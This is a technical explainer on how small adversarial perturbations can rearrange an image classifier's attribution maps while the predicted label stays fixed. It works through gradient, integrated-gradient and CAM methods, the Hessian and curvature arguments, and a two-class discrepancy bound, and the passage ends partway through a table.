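# How small adversarial perturbations can shift an image classifier's attributions while its predicted label stays the same

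## Attribution maps, perturbations and the claim to be tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "monkey" or "fish". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled pictures. Nobody can tell from those constants why a network chose a particular label, so researchers developed attribution methods, which give each pixel a score for how much it contributed to the output. Drawn over the picture as a heat map, the scores form an attribution map, or saliency map. People use these maps to check a classifier and sometimes to act on its output. For example, a doctor might choose a biopsy site by where the map is brightest.

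A change to an image that is too small to notice can often rearrange its attribution map while the predicted label stays the same. Accounts of this effect often add that importance moves from the true class to another class chosen by the attacker. It is hard to tell at a glance whether the evidence supports this claim, because "the importance moved" can mean that it moved to other pixels or to another class, and neither implies the other. Separating the two meanings requires a few definitions.

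### From pixels to a label

For the program, a picture is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each colour value of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255 or, after division, from 0 to 1. A convolutional network, the usual design in this literature, passes the list through a series of layers, each of which slides small filters across the output of the one before. By the last such layer the picture has become a stack of coarse grids, the feature maps. A cell in one of these grids holds a large number if some visual pattern (an ear, say, or a patch of scales) occurs in that part of the picture. The final layer combines the feature maps into one raw score for each class. This raw score is the logit, $f_c(x)$ for class $c$, and the label is the class with the largest logit. A last formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

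$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

An image's logits can change a lot without changing its predicted label, because the softmax preserves the order of the classes. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a picture a logit of 9 for monkey and 4 for fish. The probability of monkey is then 99.3%. With logits of 6 and 5 it would be 73.1%, and the label would still be monkey. The margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the class the attacker wants, has shrunk from 5 to 1. As long as it stays above zero, the attacker's class cannot be the label.

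A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of small changes added to an image $x$, giving a new image $x' = x + \delta$. The usual way to keep it inconspicuous is to cap the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) includes examples with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a budget of 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale as an illustration, or about 5 steps out of 255. Other researchers cap the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the number of pixels it changes. All of these limits are proxies and don't directly measure whether a person would notice the change.

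Small changes to many colour values can shift a classifier's output substantially because their effects add up. If a logit were a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights $w_i$, the most harmful perturbation within the budget would shift it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to sum over. Ghorbani and his co-authors credit Szegedy and co-workers with first showing, in 2013, that a neural network can give different labels to pictures that look identical to a person.

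### The main attribution methods

Write $I(x, c)$ for the map of picture $x$ for class $c$, and $I_i(x, c)$ for the score of pixel $i$. (Strictly, each pixel has three colour values, and software adds up or averages their scores before display.)

The oldest and cheapest method is the gradient:

$$I_i(x,c) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

It measures how fast the logit of class $c$ would change if somebody nudged pixel $i$ and left the rest alone. Some versions keep the sign instead of taking the absolute value. A close relative, gradient times input, multiplies the signed slope by the pixel's own value:

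$$I_i(x,c) = x_i \,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model this is exactly what each pixel contributes to the score. Neural networks are not linear, and for them both methods can give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a network of a single variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, entirely because of $x$. But the function is flat above $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and $x$ gets a score of zero. Smooth functions can have a milder version of the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, whose output rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 while the slope at 1 is only 0.034.

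Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, adds up slopes along a whole route instead of reading one off at the end. It starts from a baseline picture $a$ that stands for the absence of any content, typically a black image, and moves in a straight line to the picture $x$:

$$I_i(x,c) = (x_i - a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(a + \alpha(x-a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

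In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. In the example from Sarpong and Commey, it recovers the full 0.993.

Integrated gradients also has a property that much of the later argument rests on. Because the slopes along the line add up to the total climb (this is the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied to a path), the scores of all the pixels satisfy

$$\sum_i I_i(x,c) = f_c(x) - f_c(a)$$

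An attribution map satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the class's logit, up to a constant. If the baseline's logit is near zero, the map divides the class's logit among the pixels. Plain gradients lack this property, and gradient times input has it only for linear models.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the input variables. Sarpong and Commey show this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each variable. With $(1,0)$ as the baseline, it assigns 0 to the first variable and 1 to the second. Both maps sum to 1, and they differ only because the baseline changed, since the model and input are the same.

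The methods so far score individual pixels. Class activation mapping, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, scores the cells of the last feature maps. It works on networks that average each feature map over all its cells and then take a weighted sum of the averages to get the logits. Let $A_{k,i}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in cell $i$, $u$ the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Then

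$$I_i(x,c) = \frac{1}{u}\sum_k w_k^c A_{k,i}$$

Adding this up over the cells gives the weighted sum of averages, which is the logit because Zhou and his colleagues set the constant term of the last layer to zero, so CAM also satisfies completeness. The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in several of their networks, and software stretches it to the size of the picture.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks of other designs. Where there is no ready-made weight between a feature map and a class, they take the average slope of the logit with respect to that feature map, and then discard whatever comes out negative:

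$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{u}\sum_i \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{k,i}}, \qquad I_i(x,c) = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{k,i},\ 0\Big)$$

On the networks CAM was made for, Grad-CAM matches CAM up to a constant factor until it discards the negative cells. Discarding them gives a cleaner picture of the object, but the method is then no longer complete. This also explains why the literature can look inconsistent about completeness. Boopathy and colleagues count CAM as complete, while Sarpong and Commey write that CAM methods in their usual form do not decompose the output pixel by pixel. The cells of the original CAM grid add up to the logit, but the values in the enlarged picture or in a Grad-CAM map need not.

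Scaling the maps for display removes further information. Ghorbani et al. divide each map by the sum of its scores, so that all maps have the same total, and Boopathy et al. scale the maps in their illustration by the largest value. Both choices are sensible for comparing where the importance lies, but readers cannot tell from a scaled map whether the logit behind it has risen or fallen.

### One map for each class

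Every formula above contains a class $c$, which the person computing the map has to choose. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below. Selvaraju and colleagues give a similar example with a cat and a dog in one photograph. A network that sorts pictures into a thousand classes therefore has a thousand maps for each picture. Some methods separate these maps better than others. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the "cat" and "dog" maps of their photograph look almost the same under guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network.

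Users normally get only one of the thousand maps, the one for the predicted class. Ghorbani and his co-authors define importance for that class only. Software often defaults to it too. According to *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, a tutorial for the Python package pytorch_grad_cam, the program uses the highest-scoring category if the user names no other. The first item on Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting attributions is the choice of output, including whether it is a logit or a probability. Every logit enters the softmax formula, so a map of the probability of "monkey" can change because the logit for "fish" went up, while a map of the monkey logit cannot change for that reason.

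Showing the map for the predicted class by default complicates comparisons of maps from before and after an attack. If the label stays the same, both maps are for the true class, and the map for the attacker's class is never shown. If the label flips from monkey to fish, the first map is for monkey and the second is for fish, so the two would differ even if neither class's own map had changed.

### The claim in three parts

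Take $y$ as the true class, which the classifier gets right on the original picture, and $t$ as the class the attacker wants. The claim then comes apart into three statements:

1. The map can change while the label does not. The label of $x'$ is still $y$, yet $I(x',y)$ differs a lot from $I(x,y)$. One common yardstick is the top-k intersection, the share of the $k$ most important pixels that the two maps have in common.
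2. The importance leaves the true class. For a complete map this has a definite meaning: the total of $I(x',y)$ is smaller than the total of $I(x,y)$, so the logit of the true class has dropped.
3. The importance goes to the attacker's target class. The total of $I(x',t)$ is larger than that of $I(x,t)$, so the logit of the target class has risen.

People also say that importance has "left the true class" when the bright patch moves from the monkey to the leaves behind it. That claim is about pixels, so it belongs under the first heading. An invented four-pixel image, with complete maps and the logits from the earlier example, shows the difference.

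| Picture | Scores for monkey | Monkey logit | Scores for fish | Fish logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 3, 0, 0 | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Perturbed, version A | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Perturbed, version B | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 |

The classifier labels all three pictures monkey. In version A, the monkey map is reversed and its two most important pixels are both different from the original ones, but no evidence has moved to fish. In version B, monkey has lost evidence and fish has gained some, as the claim describes. Yet after scaling, the monkey map shows two thirds, one third, zero and zero both before and after the perturbation. In this example, the change a user sees in the monkey map therefore doesn't indicate whether evidence has moved between classes.

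Attackers also differ in whether they aim to keep or change the label, and in whether they target a class or an attribution map.

| | Attacker aims at a class | Attacker aims at a map |
|---|---|---|
| **Label kept** | Strengthen the evidence for a chosen wrong class, but stop before it wins | Map attack: rearrange the map of the predicted class, or steer it to a chosen target map |
| **Label changed** | Class attack: make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class | Make the classifier predict a wrong class and control the map too, usually so that it looks untouched |

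Ghorbani and his co-authors set up the map attack as a search for the $\delta$ within the budget that changes the map most while keeping the predicted label the same. In the version they call "targeted", the target is a region of the image, not a second class. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), the target is an entire heat map. One illustration perturbs a picture of a dog, using the map from a picture of a cat as the target. If the attack worked perfectly, the picture would still show a dog and be labelled dog, and its map would have the outline of a cat, but the classifier's output would contain no more evidence for "cat" than before. The attack penalises any change in the network's output for any class. This is stricter than only keeping the label the same, which leaves plenty of room for evidence to shift, as with the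 logits of 6 and 5.

Boopathy and colleagues focus on the bottom row. Their example of a class attack changes an image's label from monkey to fish. They describe the attacker as suppressing the map for the true label and promoting the map for the target label, which is nearly the wording of the second and third statements. They also discuss the cell to the right, where the attacker wants both the wrong label and an innocent-looking map, and call this an interpretability sneaking attack.

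The usual claim therefore combines the unchanged label of map attacks with the movement between classes of class attacks. That combination is the top left cell of the table, where neither kind of attack belongs, because a map attacker doesn't need to raise the logit of any other class and a class attacker has no reason to preserve the label.

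## Mathematical evidence: why the gradient can turn while the output stands still

A function of two numbers is enough to produce the effect. Take the smaller of two inputs and write it the way a neural network would compute it:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers get their nonlinearity from it, and a network built this way is piecewise linear. The space of possible images is divided into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights change abruptly at the border between two regions, called a kink.

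Consider a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. At the point (1.00, 1.01), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1.01, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has shifted all of the importance from the first input to the second.

Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, also flips its attribution. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the first input is smaller along the line to (1.00, 1.01), so the map is (1.00, 0). The second input is smaller along the line to (1.01, 1.00), so the map is (0, 1.00). Each map sums to 1.00, as completeness requires.

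The result depends on the baseline. With baseline (1, 0), both points get the map (0, 1.00), because both lines spend at least 99% of their length in the same region. With baseline (0, 0), the kink runs alongside the two lines and they never share a region. Averaging along a path therefore keeps a map stable when nearby kinks cut across the path, but does little when they run alongside it.

The gradient map changes by the same amount however close the two points are. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures the continuity of a map by the largest possible ratio between the change in the map (the sum of absolute differences) and the Euclidean length of the change in the input. Between the points (1, 1+h) and (1+h, 1), the map changes by 2 and the input by $h\sqrt2$. The ratio is about 141 for h = 0.01 and 1,414 for h = 0.001, and it grows without limit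 as h shrinks. For the function max(x₁, x₂), the paper finds the same jump on the line where the inputs are equal, both in maps based on the gradient and in a simple Taylor decomposition. A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network by fixed rules, has no jump there. The flip therefore comes from how gradients behave at kinks.

### The Hessian argument and its one-neuron model

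Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of maps through second derivatives. The Hessian $H$ is the table with entries $H_{ij}=\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$, and each entry measures how fast the slope for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H\delta$$

In a linear model every second derivative is zero, so the gradient map is the same for every picture and nobody can attack it. The simplest model with a map that can change is a single neuron, $f(x)=g(w^\top x)$, which sends a weighted sum of the pixels through a curved function $g$. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and the relative change in the score of pixel $i$ is

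$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i}=\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta$$

The attacker has the largest effect by moving the weighted sum as far as the perturbation budget allows, which is $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, or $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights. The L1 norm can grow with the number of inputs even if the Euclidean length of $w$ stays at one. If all $d$ weights are equal, each is $1/\sqrt d$ and the L1 norm is $\sqrt d$. A change of 0.01 per input then moves the weighted sum by 0.1 with 100 inputs, and by about 3.9 with the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour image.

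How much the perturbation changes the gradient depends on $g$. Suppose $g$ is the softplus, a ReLU with a rounded corner, and the weighted sum starts at 0, in the middle of the bend. The perturbation then raises the neuron's slope from 0.50 to 0.52 with 100 inputs, and from 0.50 to 0.98 with 150,528 inputs.

The growth with dimension rests on assumptions that will not hold for every neuron. Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. If one input has all the weight, the L1 norm is 1 and the sum moves by 0.01 however large the picture is. Ghorbani and colleagues also assume that $g'$ and $g''$ don't depend on the number of inputs, arguing that preprocessing and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) keep $x$ and $w$ at a roughly fixed Euclidean length. This is doubtful for $x$ if pixel values stay on a 0 to 1 scale, since a larger picture then has a larger Euclidean length.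 A neuron with equal positive weights would get a sum of 194 from a uniformly mid-grey picture of 150,528 values. A shift of 3.9 is 2% of that, and the softplus is effectively straight at 194, so the shift would barely change the gradient. The argument therefore applies only to neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, or whose constant term cancels most of the sum. Trained networks probably have many such neurons, but the one-neuron model doesn't establish that.

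A more basic problem is that every pixel's score changes by the same factor, because the right-hand side of the formula does not depend on $i$. Once the scores are divided by their total, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, this neuron's map is $|w_i|/\sum_j|w_j|$ for every image. An attacker can make the raw map brighter or dimmer but can't change which pixels are brightest, so the top-k intersection stays at 100%. The output doesn't stay the same either, since the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the output most. In the softplus example with 150,528 inputs, the output rises from 0.69 to 3.90.

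### More than one neuron

Redistribution needs at least two neurons that respond to different pixels. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, where hidden neuron $j$ has weights $w_j$ and contributes to the output with strength $v_j$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,g(w_j^\top x),\qquad \nabla f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,g'(w_j^\top x)\,w_j$$

The gradient is now a blend of weight patterns, and the proportions of the blend depend on the picture. A perturbation changes it by approximately

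$$H\delta=\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\,g''(w_j^\top x)\,(w_j^\top\delta)\,w_j$$

Each neuron has its own factor $w_j^\top\delta$, so the attacker can raise the share of one pattern while lowering the share of another.

An invented example shows how far importance can shift while the output stays the same. One softplus neuron has equal weights on the left half of a 224 by 224 colour picture and zero weights on the right half, and a second neuron has the reverse. Both weight patterns have length one, and the output is the sum of the two neurons. Constant terms make both weighted sums zero for the original picture, so the two halves are equally important. Darkening every value in the left half by 0.01, or 1% of the range, and brightening every value in the right half by 0.0037 lowers the left neuron's sum to −2.74 and raises the right neuron's to 1.01. The output stays at 1.39 because the changes in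 the two neurons' outputs cancel. But the neurons' slopes are now 0.06 and 0.73, so the right half has 92% of the importance.

Ghorbani and colleagues also use the two-layer network to compare the perturbation that changes the gradient most with the one that changes the output most. They assume that the network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs and that the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal. Among all perturbations of length one, the one that changes the gradient most then lies along the weight vector of the single hidden neuron with the largest value of $|v_j\,g''(w_j^\top x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The perturbation that changes the output most lies along the gradient, which combines the weight vectors of all the neurons. They conclude that the two directions differ unless $g'=g''$. That exception looks wrong, because a combination of several orthogonal vectors can't be parallel to one of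 them, whatever $g$ is. The directions coincide only if a single neuron makes up the whole gradient.

The derivation also gives an estimate of the angle between the two directions. If $n$ neurons contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle is $1/\sqrt n$, so the angle is 45 degrees for two neurons and 84 degrees for a hundred.

Ghorbani and colleagues measured this angle in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. The network classified 73% of test pictures correctly. Because the second derivatives of a relu network are zero wherever they exist, the researchers replaced the relus with softplus functions and continued training, and the accuracy stayed at 73%. For 1,000 pictures, they computed the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the prediction score fastest. The two directions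 were often nearly perpendicular.

The two directions would probably be nearly perpendicular even if they had little to do with each other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and two random directions in a space that large are typically within a degree or two of a right angle. Near-perpendicularity is still enough for an attacker, who can change the map considerably without using the perturbation budget to change the output. However, the evidence comes from one small softplus network, and the directions describe only infinitesimal steps.

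### The curvature theorem

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically, in a way that leaves out mere brightening and dimming. All the pictures that share the current picture's score for the predicted class form a surface, as points of equal height form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface everywhere. When a picture moves along the surface, its score does not change, and the gradient can change direction only where the surface bends.

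Moving a distance $s$ along a circle of radius $r$ turns the perpendicular by $s/r$ radians, and the curvature is $1/r$. A surface in many dimensions bends by different amounts in different directions, and $\lambda_{\max}$ denotes the curvature that is largest in absolute value. For the single neuron, the surfaces $w^\top x=\text{constant}$ are flat, so the curvature is zero and the direction of the gradient never changes, which agrees with the finding that its normalised map can't change.

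Let $h(p)=\nabla f(p)/\|\nabla f(p)\|$ be the gradient at picture $p$, scaled to length one. Their Theorem 1 concerns two pictures $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface:

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $d(p,p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the pictures along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires the network to use softplus functions, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a sharper corner. It also requires that the part of the surface inside a small ball around $p$ that contains $p_0$ be connected, and that the length of the gradient stay above some positive minimum on that part.

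The proof first bounds the network's second derivatives by $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the sizes of its weight matrices. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so the proof needs a minimum gradient length. The bound on the second derivatives and this minimum length cap the curvature at a multiple of $\beta$. Adding up the gradient's change in direction along the shortest path on the surface then gives the bound.

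We can check the theorem by hand on the min function. With a softplus in place of the relu, the points (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00) still have exactly equal outputs, so they lie on the same level surface. The last two columns give the actual change in the scaled gradient and the bound $|\lambda_{\max}|\,d$.

| β | Output at both points | Gradient at (1.00, 1.01) | Gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | Change in scaled gradient | Limit |
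|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.94 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.000, 1.000) | 1.41 | 13 |

For small β the limit is nearly exact. At β = 1,000 it is 13, which is uninformative because two vectors of length one can never differ by more than 2. A relu is the softplus with β pushed to infinity, so for relu networks the limit is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proposed smoothing the corners. Smoothing can distort the function, though. In the first row, at β = 1, it returns 0.31 where the minimum is 1.00.

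The theorem limits how far the map can move in smooth networks, but its upper limit for relu networks is infinite. An infinite limit does not prove that the map of a trained relu network moves far. The min function shows that such movement is possible, but only experiments on trained networks can show how large it is.

Dombrowski and colleagues also note that on a strongly curved surface, the route along it between two pictures can be much longer than the straight line between them. Two nearly identical pictures can therefore be far apart in $d$, the distance used in the bound. In the relu version of the min example the difference is modest, 0.020 around the corner against 0.014 straight across.

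Strictly speaking, relu networks don't have the curvature that this argument relies on. An appendix to *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), which studies the boundaries between classes, notes that the curvature of a relu network's boundary is zero or undefined everywhere, and uses averages of curvature measured at sample points. The Hessian argument has the same gap, because $H$ is zero at both points of the min example, so $H\delta$ predicts no change in the gradient, yet the gradient flips. Hessians and curvatures therefore describe a smoothed approximation of a relu network, and whether the network's gradient can change depends on whether a kink lies within the perturbation budget. There is reason to think that kinks are usually close, since *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) describes a gradient map's direction as usually consistent only in an "exceedingly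 small neighborhood" of the image.

### How a 2026 survey restates the result

Sarpong and Commey state the vulnerability in their survey as a formal "Result", which they credit to Ghorbani and colleagues and to Dombrowski and colleagues. They claim that, for a typical image, some perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most an amount proportional to $\epsilon$ but changes the attribution map by at least $C$, "where C can be made arbitrarily large". They present this as a summary of the cited constructions and offer no proof.

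Some of the wording overstates the mathematical result. A given ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and so finitely many gradients, which means its gradient map can't change by more than the largest difference between two of them. That maximum is 1.41 in the min example, and changes in maps scaled to a fixed total are also bounded. However, the ratio of the change in the map to the size of the perturbation grows without limit.

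The condition on the output is also too weak to guarantee that the label stays the same. Any perturbation of a ReLU network's input changes the output by at most a constant times $\epsilon$, but the constant can be large, and attacks that change the predicted class succeed within that limit.

The intuition given in the survey is that a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear while its attribution is piecewise constant. This is exactly true of the plain gradient but not quite true of gradient times input, which also changes with the image within each linear region.

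Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods also marks integrated gradients as continuous in the input, on the grounds that the gradient can be integrated. The min example contradicts this. With (0, 0) as the baseline, points arbitrarily close to (1, 1) get maps close to (1, 0) or close to (0, 1), depending on the side of the diagonal. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) is more careful and separates two cases. For functions with the usual relu or max kinks, integrated gradients may fail to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that no fixed constant caps the ratio of change in the map to change in the input. If the gradient is itself Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, the score of pixel $i$ is too, with a constant of at most

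$$M+\frac{|a_i-b_i|}{2}\,L$$

where $M$ is the largest slope for that pixel and $|a_i-b_i|$ is the range of values the pixel can take. The factor of one half reflects the path. Moving the endpoint by some amount moves the halfway point by half as much and leaves the baseline where it is.

### Transformers

The original arguments concern convolutional and fully connected networks. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and pass them through attention layers, where each patch takes a weighted average of information from all the patches. The standard vision transformer uses GELU, a smooth variant of relu, so its gradient changes smoothly and the Hessian argument applies to it more literally than to a relu network.

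Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, prove a stability bound for a variant of integrated gradients, assuming that both the model and its gradient are Lipschitz continuous. They test the method on transformers as well as convolutional networks. The bound has one part for the change in the model's response and another for the change in how the method divides that response among the pixels. It is a first-order result for small perturbations, and they acknowledge that its constants are generally intractable for deep networks. The theorem therefore shows that a smooth transformer's attribution map can't change abruptly, but it doesn't give a number for how far the map can move within a realistic perturbation budget.

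Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, study two kinds of attribution map for transformers. They link one kind, gradient maps, to curvature, and prove that a larger learning rate lowers the expected curvature in input space, under idealised assumptions about training near convergence. Their gradient maps use the negative log-probability of a class instead of its logit, so they also depend on the logits of other classes.

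The other kind of map displays the attention weights themselves. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of these weights depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rather than on curvature. The softmax inside an attention layer makes the weights add up to one, so entropy limits how far they can move. If no input can push a layer's entropy below some floor, the weights stay fairly even and an attacker has little room to rearrange them. With two weights, a floor of 0.9 bits lets the larger one reach 68%, while a floor of 0.5 bits lets it reach 89%. They prove that the largest possible change in the weights shrinks as the floor rises.

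They combine this with other researchers' earlier result, which implies that the floor drops as the layer's weight matrices grow, and they observe that those matrices grow with the learning rate. A training choice that makes a transformer's gradient map more stable can therefore make its attention map easier to change. Transformers are vulnerable too, but the 2019 curvature theorem doesn't fully explain their vulnerability.

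### The missing second class

All of these arguments concern the gradient map of a single output. Dombrowski and colleagues make this explicit. Only the winning class's score is constant on their surface, because the gradient map depends on no other score. The other classes' scores can change along the surface.

Suppose that the logit for monkey is min(x₁, x₂) and the logit for fish is always 0.5. Moving the input from (1.00, 1.01) to (1.01, 1.00) shifts all of the attribution in the monkey map from x₁ to x₂. At both points, the fish map is zero and the margin between the logits is 0.5.

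Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, give a formula for what a class attacker would care about, the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. For a network that is linear in a large enough region around the picture, with predicted class $y$, it is

$$\rho(x)=\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_y(x)-\nabla f_j(x)\|}$$

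Etmann and colleagues note that the region is usually too small in practice, so the formula is an approximation. It uses the differences between two classes' logits and between their gradients, and neither can be computed from the map for a single class. In the example, the formula correctly gives 0.5 at both points, even though the kink is close by. The monkey map has turned by 90 degrees, but the picture is exactly as far from the label "fish" as before.

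The same monkey map is compatible with different changes in the fish logit. If the fish logit is 0.5 + 20(x₁ − 1), it rises from 0.5 to 0.7 between the two points, and if it is 0.5 − 20(x₁ − 1), it falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The monkey logit is 1.00 and the label is monkey in every case.

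## Mathematical evidence: when importance must move from the true class to the target class

The monkey map alone cannot settle whether evidence has moved to fish, so a measure of such movement has to include the fish map. Boopathy and colleagues proposed one for class attacks. Earlier researchers had compared maps for a single class before and after an attack, but an attack that turns "monkey" into "fish" changes the maps of both classes. The two-class discrepancy averages the two changes:

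$$D(x,x')=\frac12\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,t)-I(x',t)\|_1\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the true class, $t$ the target class, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels. In the four-pixel image from the first section, version B lowers two monkey scores by 3 in total and raises one fish score by 1, so $D=2$. Version A reverses the monkey map and leaves the fish map unchanged. The four monkey scores change by 18 in total, so $D=9$, although no evidence has moved between the classes. A large discrepancy therefore doesn't prove that evidence moved, though the discrepancy can't be small if it did.

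### Proposition 1 and its proof

Suppose the maps satisfy completeness, and suppose a class attack succeeds, so that the classifier labels $x$ as $y$ and $x'$ as $t$. Boopathy and colleagues' Proposition 1 then gives

$$D(x,x')\;\ge\;\frac12\big(f_y(x)-f_t(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is half the margin of the original image. It doesn't depend on the perturbation or its budget, so a better attack can't get below it.

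The proof is short. By completeness, the rise in the target logit equals the sum of the changes in the target map's scores, and a sum of numbers is never larger than the sum of their absolute values:

$$f_t(x')-f_t(x)=\sum_i\big(I_i(x',t)-I_i(x,t)\big)\le\|I(x',t)-I(x,t)\|_1$$

The same reasoning applies to the fall in the true logit:

$$f_y(x)-f_y(x')\le\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1$$

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

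$$\big(f_y(x)-f_t(x)\big)+\big(f_t(x')-f_y(x')\big)\le 2D(x,x')$$

The second bracket is at least zero because the attack succeeded, so dropping it gives the proposition. If the original logits are 10 for monkey and 4 for fish, every successful attack toward fish changes the two maps by at least 6 in total, so the discrepancy is at least 3.

For integrated gradients, the baseline image's logit cancels in each subtraction, so the proof works for any baseline as long as both maps use the same one. Boopathy and colleagues also prove a version for maps whose scores sum to a fixed increasing function of the logit, such as the logit times a positive constant.

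The discrepancy equals half the original margin only if the attack stops exactly where the two logits tie, no monkey score rises, and no fish score falls. Boopathy and colleagues compared the two sides of the inequality on small convolutional networks, using CAM. The median discrepancy was 4.36 on CIFAR-10, against a median of 3.54 for the margin side, and 9.82 against 8.11 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The median discrepancy was therefore about a fifth above the floor set by the margin, though the gap was proportionally wider for the CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins (0.86 against 0.52 at the lowest tenth). They don't specify which attack produced the perturbed images, which matters because an attack designed to keep the maps steady would produce discrepancies near this floor by construction.

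### Extending the bound to an unchanged label

Proposition 1 requires the label to change. For map attacks, which keep the label, Boopathy and colleagues set the target class equal to the predicted class, and their measure shrinks to the map of that one class. Nothing in the proof requires this, however. One can keep $t$ as the wrong class of interest and keep the second bracket instead of dropping it. The following bound is therefore an inference from their proof, not a result they state:

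$$D(x,x')\;\ge\;\frac12\Big[\big(f_y(x)-f_t(x)\big)-\big(f_y(x')-f_t(x')\big)\Big]$$

The discrepancy is at least half the fall in the margin, whether or not the predicted label changes. Suppose logits of 10 for monkey and 4 for fish become 8.5 and 7.5. The label is still monkey, but the margin has fallen from 6 to 1. The two maps must change by at least 5 in total, so the discrepancy is at least 2.5.

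The two lines of the proof also give a separate lower bound for each map, equal to the absolute change in that map's logit. The table compares these bounds with the bound from the margin, starting from logits of 10 and 4.

| Logits after the perturbation (monkey, fish) | Label | Margin | Least change in monkey map | Least change in fish map | Least total change implied by the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
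| 10, 4 | monkey | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
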